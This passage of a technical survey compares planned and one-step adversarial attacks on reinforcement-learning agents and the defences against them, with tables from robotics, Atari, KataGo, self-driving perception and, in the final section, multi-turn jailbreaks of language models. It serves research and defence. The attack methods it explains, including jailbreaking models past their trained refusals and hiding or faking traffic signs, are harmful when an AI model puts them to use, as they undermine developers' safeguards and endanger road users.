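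In the junction example, RADIAL's term is zero for the planned attack, even though the attack reduces the robot's return by 18. The term is zero because turning at J has an advantage of 10 − 10 = 0 and the undisturbed robot never visits K. The smoothness term is above zero because the attack changes the robot's action at J.

Adding the smoothness penalty raised the worst return under attack on all three robots tested, for both RADIAL and WocaR. For WocaR, it rose by 4,486 on HalfCheetah, 555 on Hopper and 4,259 on Walker2d. WocaR's return without an attack fell on all three, with the largest drop, 25%, on Walker2d.

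Every penalty also needs a weight, which designers usually choose by trial and error and then keep fixed. Andam and colleagues instead let the designer specify how much return an agent may lose to an attack, for example 20%. During training, the weight rises while an estimated bound on the loss exceeds this limit and falls otherwise. They call the method RaC, for "robustness as a constraint". This table gives each agent's return, first without an attack and then under the most damaging of three types of attack, with 2,328 attackers per agent.

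| Robot | RADIAL | RADIAL with smoothness penalty | RaC-Radial |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,054 / 4,028 | 5,272 / 4,614 | 5,903 / 3,728 |
| Hopper | 3,487 / 859 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 2,617 / 1,487 |
| Walker2d | 3,114 / 543 | 4,588 / 3,977 | 5,585 / 4,644 |

RaC-Radial had the best worst-case return on Hopper and Walker2d but the lowest of the three on HalfCheetah. A version that constrains only the smoothness penalty improved on the fixed-weight version by 1,006 on HalfCheetah and 3,465 on Walker2d, but did slightly worse on Hopper. These are the best agents from a search over training settings, so a typical training run may do worse.

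The tolerance did not reliably limit the loss. The RaC-Radial agents in the table had tolerances of 20% on HalfCheetah and Hopper and 10% on Walker2d, but they lost 37%, 43% and 17% respectively under the worst attacks. The method estimates the largest advantage from recent episodes and leaves out some terms of the bound, and training may end before the agent satisfies the constraint. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 20% at γ = 0.99 would be very demanding, because under the corrected version of Theorem 5 the average shift in the action distribution could be no more than 0.001.

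## Defences built for attackers that plan

In the junction example, a robot that trains only against one-step attacks never encounters the ledge at K. The attacker stalls it at J on every step, so it learns to resist stalling, but a planning attacker can still turn it and make it fall, for a return of −8. Making the robot safe only at K raises its worst return to 0. A defence has to cover every state an attacker can lead the victim to, including states the victim would never visit by itself.

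To get its full return of 10 back, the robot has to resist stalling and either falling or turning. If it resists falling, turning does no harm. If it resists turning, it never reaches the ledge, so it doesn't matter how easily it would fall there.

A victim can also avoid danger by taking another route. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge, which is better in clear weather, or a long, wide one, which is safer in fog. Stabilising each steering decision makes the narrow bridge less dangerous, but the agent has a reason to choose the wide one only if its training accounts for later losses.

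### Training against a learned attacker

Zhang and colleagues proposed alternating training with learned adversaries, or ATLA, in the same 2021 paper as the SA-RL attack. It repeats two steps:

1. Freeze the attacker, run the victim on false observations, and update the victim with PPO.
2. Freeze the victim, run the attacker against it, and update the attacker to lower the victim's return.

The attacker and the victim each get one update per turn, so the victim always changes before the attacker finishes training. The victim learns from the false observations it acted on, because training it on the true states gave worse results.

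This alternation can cycle. Suppose the robot can resist only one mistake at a time. When an attacker turns it and makes it fall, the robot learns to resist falling. The attacker then switches to making it stall, the robot learns to resist that instead, and the attacker returns to its first plan. The robot's worst return is 0 or −8, depending on when training stops. GRAD guards against such cycles by keeping earlier attackers in its training population.

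False observations make memory useful, so Zhang and colleagues also trained victims with an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next. A third version added a smoothness penalty like SA-PPO's. For each method they trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness. The table gives that agent's lowest return under six types of attack, including 100 to 200 SA-RL attackers.

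| Victim | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| Ordinary PPO with memory | 784 | 1,259 | −886 | −513 |
| SA-PPO | 1,076 | 2,908 | 3,028 | 2,511 |
| ATLA | 976 | 2,213 | 2,170 | 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 1,224 | 3,219 | 2,485 | 716 |
| ATLA with memory and smoothness penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 4,806 | 3,765 |

Memory did little for ordinary agents but helped ATLA agents on all four robots. On Ant, most of the improvement came from the smoothness penalty, which raised the worst return from 716 to 3,765. According to the paper's text, plain ATLA beat SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but SA-PPO was ahead on every robot in the paper's own figures.

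Zhang and colleagues tried larger smoothness penalties for SA-PPO on Hopper, but it never matched the full version of ATLA. At the largest penalty, the agent's return without an attack fell to 1,436, from 3,705 at the usual setting.

Training against a one-step attack that follows a critic's gradient gave worst returns of 291 on Hopper, 733 on Walker2d, 447 on HalfCheetah and −672 on Ant. Plain ATLA did better on all four, but the one-step attack was weak, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of planning.

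### PA-ATLA

Sun and colleagues replaced the SA-RL attacker in this loop with PA-AD and called the result PA-ATLA. They compared it with SA-PPO and with the full version of ATLA, which has memory and a smoothness penalty. Each cell gives the return under SA-RL, followed by the return under PA-AD.

| Robot | SA-PPO | ATLA | PA-ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,076 / 856 | 1,772 / 1,232 | 1,529 / 2,521 |
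| Walker2d | 2,908 / 1,042 | 3,663 / 1,224 | 3,450 / 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,028 / 2,512 | 5,058 / 2,576 | 4,872 / 3,840 |
| Ant | 2,511 / −1,296 | 3,765 / 220 | 3,694 / 2,986 |

Before PA-AD, SA-PPO and ATLA both seemed to protect Ant fairly well. With the same perturbation budget as SA-RL, PA-AD brought the SA-PPO agent's return below zero and the ATLA agent's return close to zero.

Each alternating method did better against the attacker it had trained with. ATLA led PA-ATLA by only 71 to 243 points under SA-RL, while PA-ATLA led ATLA by 1,024 to 2,766 points under PA-AD. Training with PA-AD, the stronger attacker, therefore carried over well to SA-RL, but training with SA-RL did not carry over well to PA-AD.

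These agents trained for 5 million steps, or 10 million on Ant. When Sun and colleagues cut training to 2 million steps, or 5 million on Ant, PA-ATLA's return under PA-AD fell by more than half on Hopper (to 1,024), Walker2d (to 1,072) and HalfCheetah (to 1,670). On Ant it fell only to 2,403.

PA-ATLA was also tested in the Atari game BankHeist, with an attack budget of 3/255. Under the PA-AD attack, an ordinary agent scored 284, one trained against MinBest scored 521, one trained with a smoothness penalty scored 644, and the PA-ATLA agent scored 757. The PA-ATLA agent also scored higher without an attack (1,076) than the MinBest-trained agent (948).

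### Computing the worst case without an attacker

Training a second agent is expensive, and if that agent learns badly, the victim looks safer than it is. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, avoid the second agent with a method called WocaR-RL. It trains an extra critic W that estimates the victim's return if the attack continues:

W(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ × min over a′ in A(s′) of W(s′, a′)]

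A(s′) contains every action that some permitted false observation would make the victim take in s′. Liang and colleagues prove that this update is a contraction whose fixed point is the victim's value under the strongest attack. They train W on recorded steps, moving W(s, a) towards r + γ × min W(s′, a′), where r is the recorded reward and the minimum is over actions a′ in A(s′). The records needn't come from an attacked victim, because taking the minimum already accounts for the attack.

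The set A(s′) comes from guaranteed bounds on the network's output. These bounds may include actions that no perturbation can cause, so W can be too low, but it can be too high only through errors in training the critic.

The victim's training then adds two terms to its usual objective. The first favours actions with a high W. The second is a smoothness penalty, weighted more heavily in states where the best and worst actions are further apart in ordinary value.

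Both additions help in the junction example. Staying and turning at J have the same ordinary value, 10, so ordinary training does not distinguish between them. The worst-case values favour staying, at −6.2 compared with −8 for turning. The penalty's weight is 10 − 9 = 1 at J and 10 − (−10) = 20 at K, so training puts the most weight on stability at the ledge.

But this works only if the training data includes K. The undisturbed robot never goes there, so W can't learn how bad a fall is unless random exploration sometimes turns the robot and makes it fall. A learned attacker would look for the ledge on purpose.

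The results for BankHeist, again at 3/255, show what the longer view can add. PGD and MinBest are one-step attacks, and PA-AD plans.

| Agent | No attack | PGD | MinBest | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deep Q-network | 1,308 | 0 | 119 | 102 |
| SA-DQN | 1,245 | 1,176 | 1,024 | 489 |
| RADIAL | 1,178 | 1,176 | 928 | 508 |
| WocaR | 1,220 | 1,214 | 1,045 | 754 |

The three defended agents scored within about 3% of each other under PGD, but WocaR scored 48% higher than the next best under PA-AD. The three were closer in Pong, where WocaR scored 19.7, SA-DQN 18.7 and RADIAL 13.2.

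Many training algorithms for robots are off-policy, meaning they reuse experience from earlier versions of the agent. Alternating training can't easily do this, because the attacker needs fresh experience with the victim every time the victim changes. Nakanishi and colleagues avoid the problem with the identity that Russo and Proutiere used to make attacks easier to learn. The attacker's value for a false observation is minus Q̃ for the action that the observation causes, where Q̃ is the victim's action value while the attack continues. The attacker can therefore use the victim's critic to choose false observations, and it doesn't need a critic or experience of its own.

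The method also softens the attack. Instead of always showing the most harmful observation, the attacker pays a penalty for straying from a chosen distribution, such as a uniform one over the permitted observations. With a common form of this penalty, and leaving out a separate term that rewards randomness, it shows ŝ with probability proportional to

exp(−Q̃(s, π(ŝ)) / α)

If two false observations lead to actions worth 10 and 8, and α = 1, the attacker picks the second, more harmful one 88% of the time. As α increases, the attacker's behaviour shifts from the strongest attack towards random noise.

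### Advis: reweighting ordinary experience

Andam and colleagues go further and drop the extra critic as well. Their method, Advis, estimates the return under attack from ordinary episodes, by giving more weight to those that an attacker would make more likely. The weight of a sequence of steps is

ρ = π*(a₀ | s₀)/π(a₀ | s₀) × π*(a₁ | s₁)/π(a₁ | s₁) × …

where π is the policy that collected the data and π* gives each action's probability under attack. Suppose the exploring robot turns at J 1% of the time and falls at K 1% of the time, and a perturbation can raise either figure to 20%. A recorded turn followed by a fall then counts 20 × 20 = 400 times.

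This estimate is very noisy. The robot turns and falls in its first two steps only once in 10,000 attempts, so a batch of 1,000 episodes has about a 10% chance of containing an example. The weights of ordinary sequences also shrink towards zero. If each correct action becomes 80% likely instead of 99%, a sequence of 50 correct actions has a weight of about 0.00002. Andam and colleagues reduce the noise by increasing the budget gradually during training, using estimators that rescale the weights, and working with short stretches of each episode, though short stretches limit how many steps ahead the estimate covers.

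Advis doesn't model an attacker that plans, although Andam and colleagues describe it as capturing long-term robustness. It takes π* from RADIAL's rule, under which the attacker suppresses every action with a positive ordinary advantage, calculated as if the future were undisturbed. In the version of the junction example where turning earns 1.1, turning has an advantage of 0.1, so the attacker in Advis would make turning as rare as possible. Advis would therefore miss the planned attack that lowers the return to −7.9. WocaR's critic takes a minimum at every later step, so with enough data it would find that attack.

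RADIAL's rule also sets each action's probability separately, so the probabilities may not add up to one. If they don't, the estimate doesn't exactly match any real attack.

### What the methods cost

Andam and colleagues timed the training of six defences on HalfCheetah, using their own code for all of them. The last column gives each training time as a multiple of ordinary PPO's.

| Method | Extra experience | Extra networks | Training time |
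|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | none | none | 1.9 |
| RADIAL | none | none | 2.0 |
| ATLA | to train the attacker | attacker | 2.1 |
| PA-ATLA | to train the attacker | attacker | 3.9 |
| WocaR | none | worst-case critic | 2.1 |
| Advis | none | none | 1.4 |

The Advis figure is for a version that uses batches of about the same size as the other methods do. The default version, which uses larger batches and more parallel simulations, finished faster than ordinary PPO.

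Liang and colleagues found a larger reduction in training in their own experiments. WocaR needed half as many training steps as ATLA on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and three quarters as many on Ant. In Atari games, it trained in about 18 hours, compared with 17 for RADIAL and 35 for SA-DQN.

The two groups disagree about how much time PA-AD takes. Sun and colleagues trained PA-AD attackers faster than SA-RL attackers on the three robots for which they timed both. In Andam and colleagues' code, PA-ATLA took almost twice as long as ATLA, mostly because collecting experience took longer.

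### Does planning for the whole episode beat stability?

Up to 2022, most of the evidence favoured defences that consider the whole episode. PA-AD exposed weaknesses in agents trained only for stability. For example, a RADIAL agent in RoadRunner scored 39,102 without an attack, but 9,808 under MinBest and 1,366 under PA-AD at a budget of 3/255. An SA-DQN agent lost much less of its score at a budget of 1/255, falling from 46,440 to 40,422 under MinBest and 38,652 under PA-AD.

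The larger test by Andam and colleagues suggests the opposite. They trained every method for 2 million steps, without memory and without adding SA-PPO's penalty to the other defences. They then attacked each agent with 2,328 learned attackers. Each cell gives the return without an attack, followed by the lowest return under attack.

| Defence | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
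| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| WocaR | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR are the three methods here designed to resist attackers that plan. Of the nine combinations of these methods with the three robots, only PA-ATLA on Walker2d beat the better of the two stability defences. Advis had the highest worst return on every robot, but it builds on RADIAL's one-step rule.

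This test put the alternating methods at a disadvantage. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, ATLA's worst return on HalfCheetah was 4,806 with all its parts and 2,170 without memory or the smoothness penalty. In this test it was 343, after less than half as much training and with many more attackers. The test therefore doesn't show how well full versions of ATLA or PA-ATLA would do after longer training. It also leaves out Ant, where PA-ATLA had its largest lead.

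There is another reason to be cautious about WocaR's earlier results. Andam and colleagues found that its released code leaves out the weights that increase the smoothness penalty in critical states. The code also computes the output bounds for a budget of 0.01 on every robot, while the attacks on HalfCheetah use 0.15.

The spread between training runs is large too, especially on Walker2d. There, Advis did better than SA-PPO when Andam and colleagues averaged over the most damaging 2% of attackers or fewer, but SA-PPO did better when they included more. On Hopper, Advis's robustness came with the lowest return of any method when nobody attacked.

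Planning for the whole episode might need stability first, because if a perturbation can cause any action in any state, the attacker makes every decision and the victim's own preferences have no effect on its worst return. In the junction example, a robot that can make all three mistakes gets −8 from J whether it prefers to stay or turn. Training can improve its worst return only by making some mistakes harder to cause. After that, the victim's choice of which states to visit can also matter. This fits the results for Ant, where ATLA had little effect until Zhang and colleagues added the smoothness penalty.

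### Facing an unfamiliar attacker

A victim that trains with one attacker may learn defences specific to that attacker. Liang and colleagues noticed that a PA-ATLA agent on Walker2d had learned to hop on one leg, and thought this might be an example. Their WocaR agent lowered its body instead, which would plausibly help against any push.

The larger test gives more direct evidence. Robust Sarsa damaged the PA-ATLA agent for Walker2d far more than any trained planner did, so training against PA-AD had not prepared that agent for a one-step attack. PA-AD wasn't the most damaging attack on the PA-ATLA agents for the other two robots either. For the ATLA agents, SA-RL, the attack used to train them, did the most damage on HalfCheetah, but Robust Sarsa did the most on Hopper and Walker2d.

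PA-ATLA's training adversary was evidently much weaker than the strongest possible planner, so the victim learned to resist only the attacks that adversary had found. SA-PPO, RADIAL, WocaR and Advis have no training adversary to overfit to, but the table shows that avoiding this kind of overfitting isn't enough to make an agent robust.

### Switching between prepared policies

All these defences settle on one policy before the attack begins. A policy that is ready for the worst attack may earn less than necessary when the real attack is weak or absent. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, prepare several policies and let the victim change between them from one episode to the next:

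1. Draw a policy at random according to the current weights, and use it for the whole episode.
2. Divide the episode's total reward by the probability of having drawn that policy, so that rarely used policies get fair credit.
3. Add the result to the policy's running total, and give policies with higher totals exponentially more weight.

This is a standard algorithm for choosing between options whose rewards may change in any way. The victim doesn't have to recognise the attack, because the algorithm needs only the victim's own rewards.

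Suppose the robot in the junction example has two prepared policies:

| Prepared policy | Attacker stalls it | Attacker turns it, then makes it fall |
|---|---|---|
| Resists stalling | 10 | −8 |
| Resists falling | 0 | 10 |

Neither policy alone can guarantee more than 0. But if the attacker sticks to one of these attacks, the switching robot will eventually earn close to 10.

Liu and colleagues measure success by regret, which is how much more the best single policy would have earned against the same attacks. With n prepared policies, T episodes of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the expected regret per episode is at most

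2H × √(n ln n / T)

The victim needs about 550 episodes with two policies and 3,200 with five to bring this below 10% of the largest possible return. It may learn faster in practice, but it will have some bad episodes first, which is a serious problem if a bad episode means a fall.

The bound compares the victim only with its own prepared policies. Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can efficiently guarantee low regret compared with every possible policy, even if the attacker can disguise each state as only one other. Their proof uses states that look alike but behave very differently, so it may not apply when small perturbations confuse only similar states.

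Choosing the set is therefore important. A policy is dominated if some random mixture of the others does at least as well against every attack, so the victim doesn't need it. Liu and colleagues build the set by repeatedly looking for a policy that the existing ones don't dominate. They prove that a finite set is always enough, but that some problems need a large one. They report better returns than earlier defences on simulated robots, both with and without attacks.

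An attacker that watches the robot can limit the benefit of switching. It can try to stall the robot once. If the robot stalls, the attacker keeps stalling it, for a return of 0. If the robot doesn't stall, the attacker turns it and makes it fall, for a return of 1 + 0.9 × (−8) = −6.2. Against this attacker, the switching robot settles on the policy that resists falling and earns 0, no more than a fixed policy would. Liu and colleagues' model excludes this attacker because attacks in the model depend on the state and the time step but not on how the victim reacted earlier.

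### When the attacker plans around the defender's learning

When a defender learns during use, an attacker can plan around that learning. For example, the attacker could stall the robot until it relies on the policy that resists stalling, then start making it fall.

*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies repeated games in which an agent can manipulate what a principal learns about it. In each round, the principal commits to a strategy, such as a patrol schedule for several targets, and the agent responds. The principal has to learn what the agent wants from these responses. A myopic agent always picks what is best for it now, which reveals its preferences. A patient agent may attack a less attractive target for a while so that the patrols move away from the one it wants most.

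Haghtalab and colleagues reduce this problem to learning from myopic agents whose responses are slightly wrong. One way to make a patient agent behave almost myopically is to react late. Suppose the agent's payoff in each round lies between 0 and 1, it discounts later rounds by γ, and the principal uses only responses that are at least D rounds old. A misleading response then can't affect the agent's payoffs for D rounds, so it can gain the agent at most

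γᴰ + γᴰ⁺¹ + γᴰ⁺² + … = γᴰ / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a delay of 66 rounds keeps the agent's future gain from misleading the principal below 0.01. The agent will then give up less than 0.01 of immediate payoff to mislead the principal, so a learning method that tolerates errors of that size still works. With γ = 0.99, the delay has to be 917 rounds, and no finite delay works against an agent that doesn't discount future payoffs.

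Haghtalab and colleagues apply this approach to patrol games, pricing when demand is unknown, and classifiers that people try to game. For patrol games with n targets, they also reduce the number of rounds needed for learning from order n³ to roughly order n.

Delay does not help a victim with a fixed policy, because there is no learning to slow down. When an attacker turns the robot at J, the robot is at the ledge one step later. For a robot that switches policies between episodes, delay makes deception less attractive to an impatient attacker, but the robot also keeps using a bad policy for longer after the attack changes.

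## Planned attacks in Go, driving and conversation

An opponent in a game, another driver or a person typing to a chatbot has no per-step budget ε, but can affect the victim only through ordinary moves, objects or words. One-step attacks are harder to define in these settings, because a game opponent has to keep moving after the first disturbance. The closest equivalent is an attacker that picks each move assuming ordinary play will follow.

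### Contests between simulated robots

Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against fixed victims and rewarded the attackers only at the end of each contest. The attackers trained for 20 million steps, while the victims had already trained for at least 680 million against earlier versions of their original opponents.

In one contest, a runner had to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time. The adversarial one won 86% of the time without standing up, because seeing its contorted body made the runner fall over. Blockers that lay still or moved at random won less than 1% of the time, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to win.

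To find out how the attack worked, Gleave and colleagues replaced the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical one. Unable to see its opponent, the runner beat the adversarial blocker 99% of the time, but its losses to the normal blocker rose from 47% to 78%. The attack therefore works through what the victim sees, like an attack on observations, rather than through physical force.

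It is less clear that the attack needs planning. The training method counts as planning because it rewards the outcome of the whole contest. But a posture that confuses the runner at every moment doesn't need early movements to set up later ones, and the experiment had no one-step attacker for comparison.

Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new blocker against the retrained runner. The new blocker won at least as often as the first had, but it used a different method, tripping the runner by lying in its path.

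### KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores how the game might continue. The number of positions it examines per move, called visits, measures how far it searches.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers that could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. The attackers used a tree search that predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's own network.

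The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They trained a second attacker against the patched program. This one lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, surrounds the ring and captures it. The cyclic attack, as they call it, also works on KataGo without the patch:

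| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and the attacker otherwise plays so badly that human amateurs beat it. One member of the team, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help.

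### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against the improved program, and the retrained attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

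*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was further training on cyclic positions. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and retraining KataGo. The third was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a type of network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which some suspected was why it misjudged large rings.

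The table shows how newly trained attackers did against each defence. It includes the earlier result from Wang and colleagues and one from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project by the research organisation FAR.AI.

| Defence | New attack | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions, May 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
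| Cyclic positions, December 2023 | cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic positions, May 2024 | cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

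Every defence failed against at least one new attacker, though most of the win rates were well below the original 97%. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the computation its victim had needed, and the gift attacker used 6%.

The vision transformer lost 2.5% of its games to the original attacker, even though that attacker had never trained against it. This rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program practises against an opponent that chooses moves the same way, so training gives it little incentive to explore unusual positions.

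Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) had more success with a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers (*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*). On 24 recorded games by the original cyclic attacker, the probability of a successful attack fell from 70% to 24%. But they didn't train a new attacker against the mixed network, which is the test the other defences failed.

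Defending against a known attack was much easier. In the nine-round experiment, each retrained victim usually beat all the earlier attackers, and finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. The attackers that beat a defence had trained against it, so the experiments show that letting the attacker adapt matters. They don't show whether planning matters, because all of these attackers plan, including those that a defence stopped.

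### A plan that needs a blind spot

The cyclic attack takes many moves to prepare. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of a game it loses, and often falls only one move before the capture. The attacker's moves therefore look terrible by KataGo's estimates. Those estimates assume an opponent that plays like KataGo, and an attacker that used them to choose its moves would play ordinary Go. MinQ makes the same mistake in the junction example, where it never turns the robot towards the ledge.

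However, the ledge really is worth 10 to a robot that nobody attacks again, whereas KataGo misjudges the position itself, which a human player can often judge correctly. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains that rings are rare in self-play and come in a huge number of varieties, so too few appear for the network to learn them well. An attacker finds one or two varieties that work and has little reason to look for others. This would explain why each defence left some cyclic attack available.

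The gift attack needs much less preparation. KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then prevents KataGo from recapturing. The developer says this blind spot is only two or three moves deep, so extra search fixes it more easily than the cyclic attack. That is some evidence that longer plans are harder to defend against, at least for a victim that relies on looking ahead. But plan length isn't the only factor, since one of the cyclic attackers in the table also fell from 81% to 4% when its victim searched more.

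Wang and colleagues also varied how far the attacker looked ahead during a game. It did best with 128 to 600 visits per move, and they conclude that the strategy gains nothing from greater look-ahead. The strategy may still involve planning, because the attacker's network had already learned in training which positions lead to a capture. Some search during the game also matters, at least for the separately trained attacker, which won 81% of its games with 600 visits per move but only 13% without search.

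### Why a missed stop sign need not cause an accident

Many attacks on self-driving cars use a printed pattern to hide an object from the camera. Researchers usually measured success by the share of video frames in which the detector missed the object. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether such attacks make a car run a stop sign. They filmed printed signs from a range of distances, measured how often each detector missed them, and fed these error rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and braking.

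The attacks succeeded in up to 71% of frames on average, but none caused a violation at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour. A car can still respond to a sign that it misses in some frames, because its tracker keeps the sign in memory until several consecutive frames, such as six, pass without a detection. If each frame independently had a 70% chance of missing the sign, the probability of missing it in all six frames of a given run would be only 0.7⁶, or about 12%. One of the tested trackers waits for 40 frames.

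The 71% average also doesn't show where the misses occur. It gives equal weight to nine distance ranges, and in five of them, all beyond 20 metres, the detector couldn't detect an unaltered sign either. By the same measure, it missed the unaltered sign 66% of the time. At 30 miles per hour the car needs about 15 metres to stop, so the misses matter only if the car still hasn't detected the sign by that distance.

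Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the whole approach to the sign. They matched the sign sizes used in the design to those a moving camera would see, and concentrated on the distances at which the car could still stop in time if it detected the sign. The table shows how often the car ran the sign, with ten runs per entry. YOLO is a widely used family of object detectors.

| Detector | Speed (mph) | Original attack | Realistic sizes only | Critical distances only | Both |
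|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 25 | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| YOLO v3 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| YOLO v5 | 25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| YOLO v5 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| YOLO v5 | 35 | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

(The 10% result needed a further adjustment to the pattern.)

With both changes, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average, while the share of frames with a missed sign rose by only 17 to 21 points. In a similar test with pedestrians, the collision rate rose from 47% to 82%.

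The printed pattern stays the same throughout the drive, so this attacker doesn't choose a sequence of disturbances. It resembles the attacker that fixes its schedule in advance in the junction example. It has an advantage over the original attacks because, unlike them, it judges each frame by its effect on where the car ends up.

### Memory in commercial cars

A longer memory makes a sign even harder to hide. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published hiding attacks on four commercial car models. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, and worked every time in the other two. They were developed on substitute models, so some may have failed because their patterns didn't transfer to the cars' own detectors.

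Another likely reason is that the cars often remember a detected sign until they have passed it. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attack that creates a false sign has to succeed only once. Suppose there are 20 such moments and the outcomes are independent. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each moment works only 12% of the time overall, while an attack with a 10% chance of creating a false sign at each moment works 88% of the time.

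Wang, Xie and colleagues recalculated earlier results with this kind of memory included. Some attacks that hide a sign had reported success rates of about 50% to 90%, but these fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the detector. However, the memory makes a car more vulnerable to false signs.

### Errors that build up, and other traffic

Small errors can also add up without any plan. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) studied two NVIDIA driving models that write out their reasoning before choosing a path. At each step of a simulated drive, they randomly corrupted the text input with changes such as odd capitals or scrambled words, without searching for a harmful version. The car strayed from its path in up to 72% of runs, and collisions became more common. The measure favors the attack, because a run counts if the extra deviation passes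 a threshold over any sufficiently long stretch. Even so, the harm came from repeating the corruption and from each error changing the car's next observations. Simple text-filtering rules removed much of the problem.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, a 2026 paper, studies an attack on collaborative perception, in which cars share what they see. The attacker shifts the reported position of another vehicle by at most half a metre. In simulation, this made the victim car brake on a clear road or fail to brake for a stopped vehicle. The paper's defence detected the attack in all 22 test runs, whether or not the attack had succeeded.

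An attacker can also control another vehicle on the road. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving via Distilled Planner Surrogates* (2026) describes an attack that plans one vehicle's steering and acceleration over a whole scene so that it collides with the victim. The manoeuvres must be physically possible, stay on the road and avoid other traffic. This is a fully planned attack, because an early lane change can set up a later collision. Repeated searches tended to find the same failure, as they did in Go, so the method forces its attacks to differ.

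*KG-ASG* (2026), another method for generating dangerous traffic, notes that attacks usually succeed less often when the victim can brake, steer or change its timing than when it follows a recorded path. An attack planned for a recorded path relies on fixed timing, so it can fail if the victim brakes unexpectedly, even once. When *KG-ASG* used the victim's reactions to revise the attack, attacks succeeded more often against every driving system tested. That improvement comes from feedback and further attempts, so it doesn't measure the value of planning.

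### Several messages or one

A language model's reply depends on the whole conversation, so an attacker could use an early message to make a later one more likely to work. Researchers have studied this mainly with jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model do something its developers trained it to refuse.

A higher success rate over several turns doesn't by itself show that planning helps. An attacker with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt will succeed at least once in five attempts 83% of the time, without any plan. It can also use each refusal to adjust its next message. Planning helps only if an earlier message makes a later one more likely to work.

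In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) gave unsuccessful attacks five more turns, using 159 test requests and six victim models. The success rate rose by an average of 9 percentage points for one attack method and 14 for another. These gains combine the effects of planning, feedback and repeated attempts.

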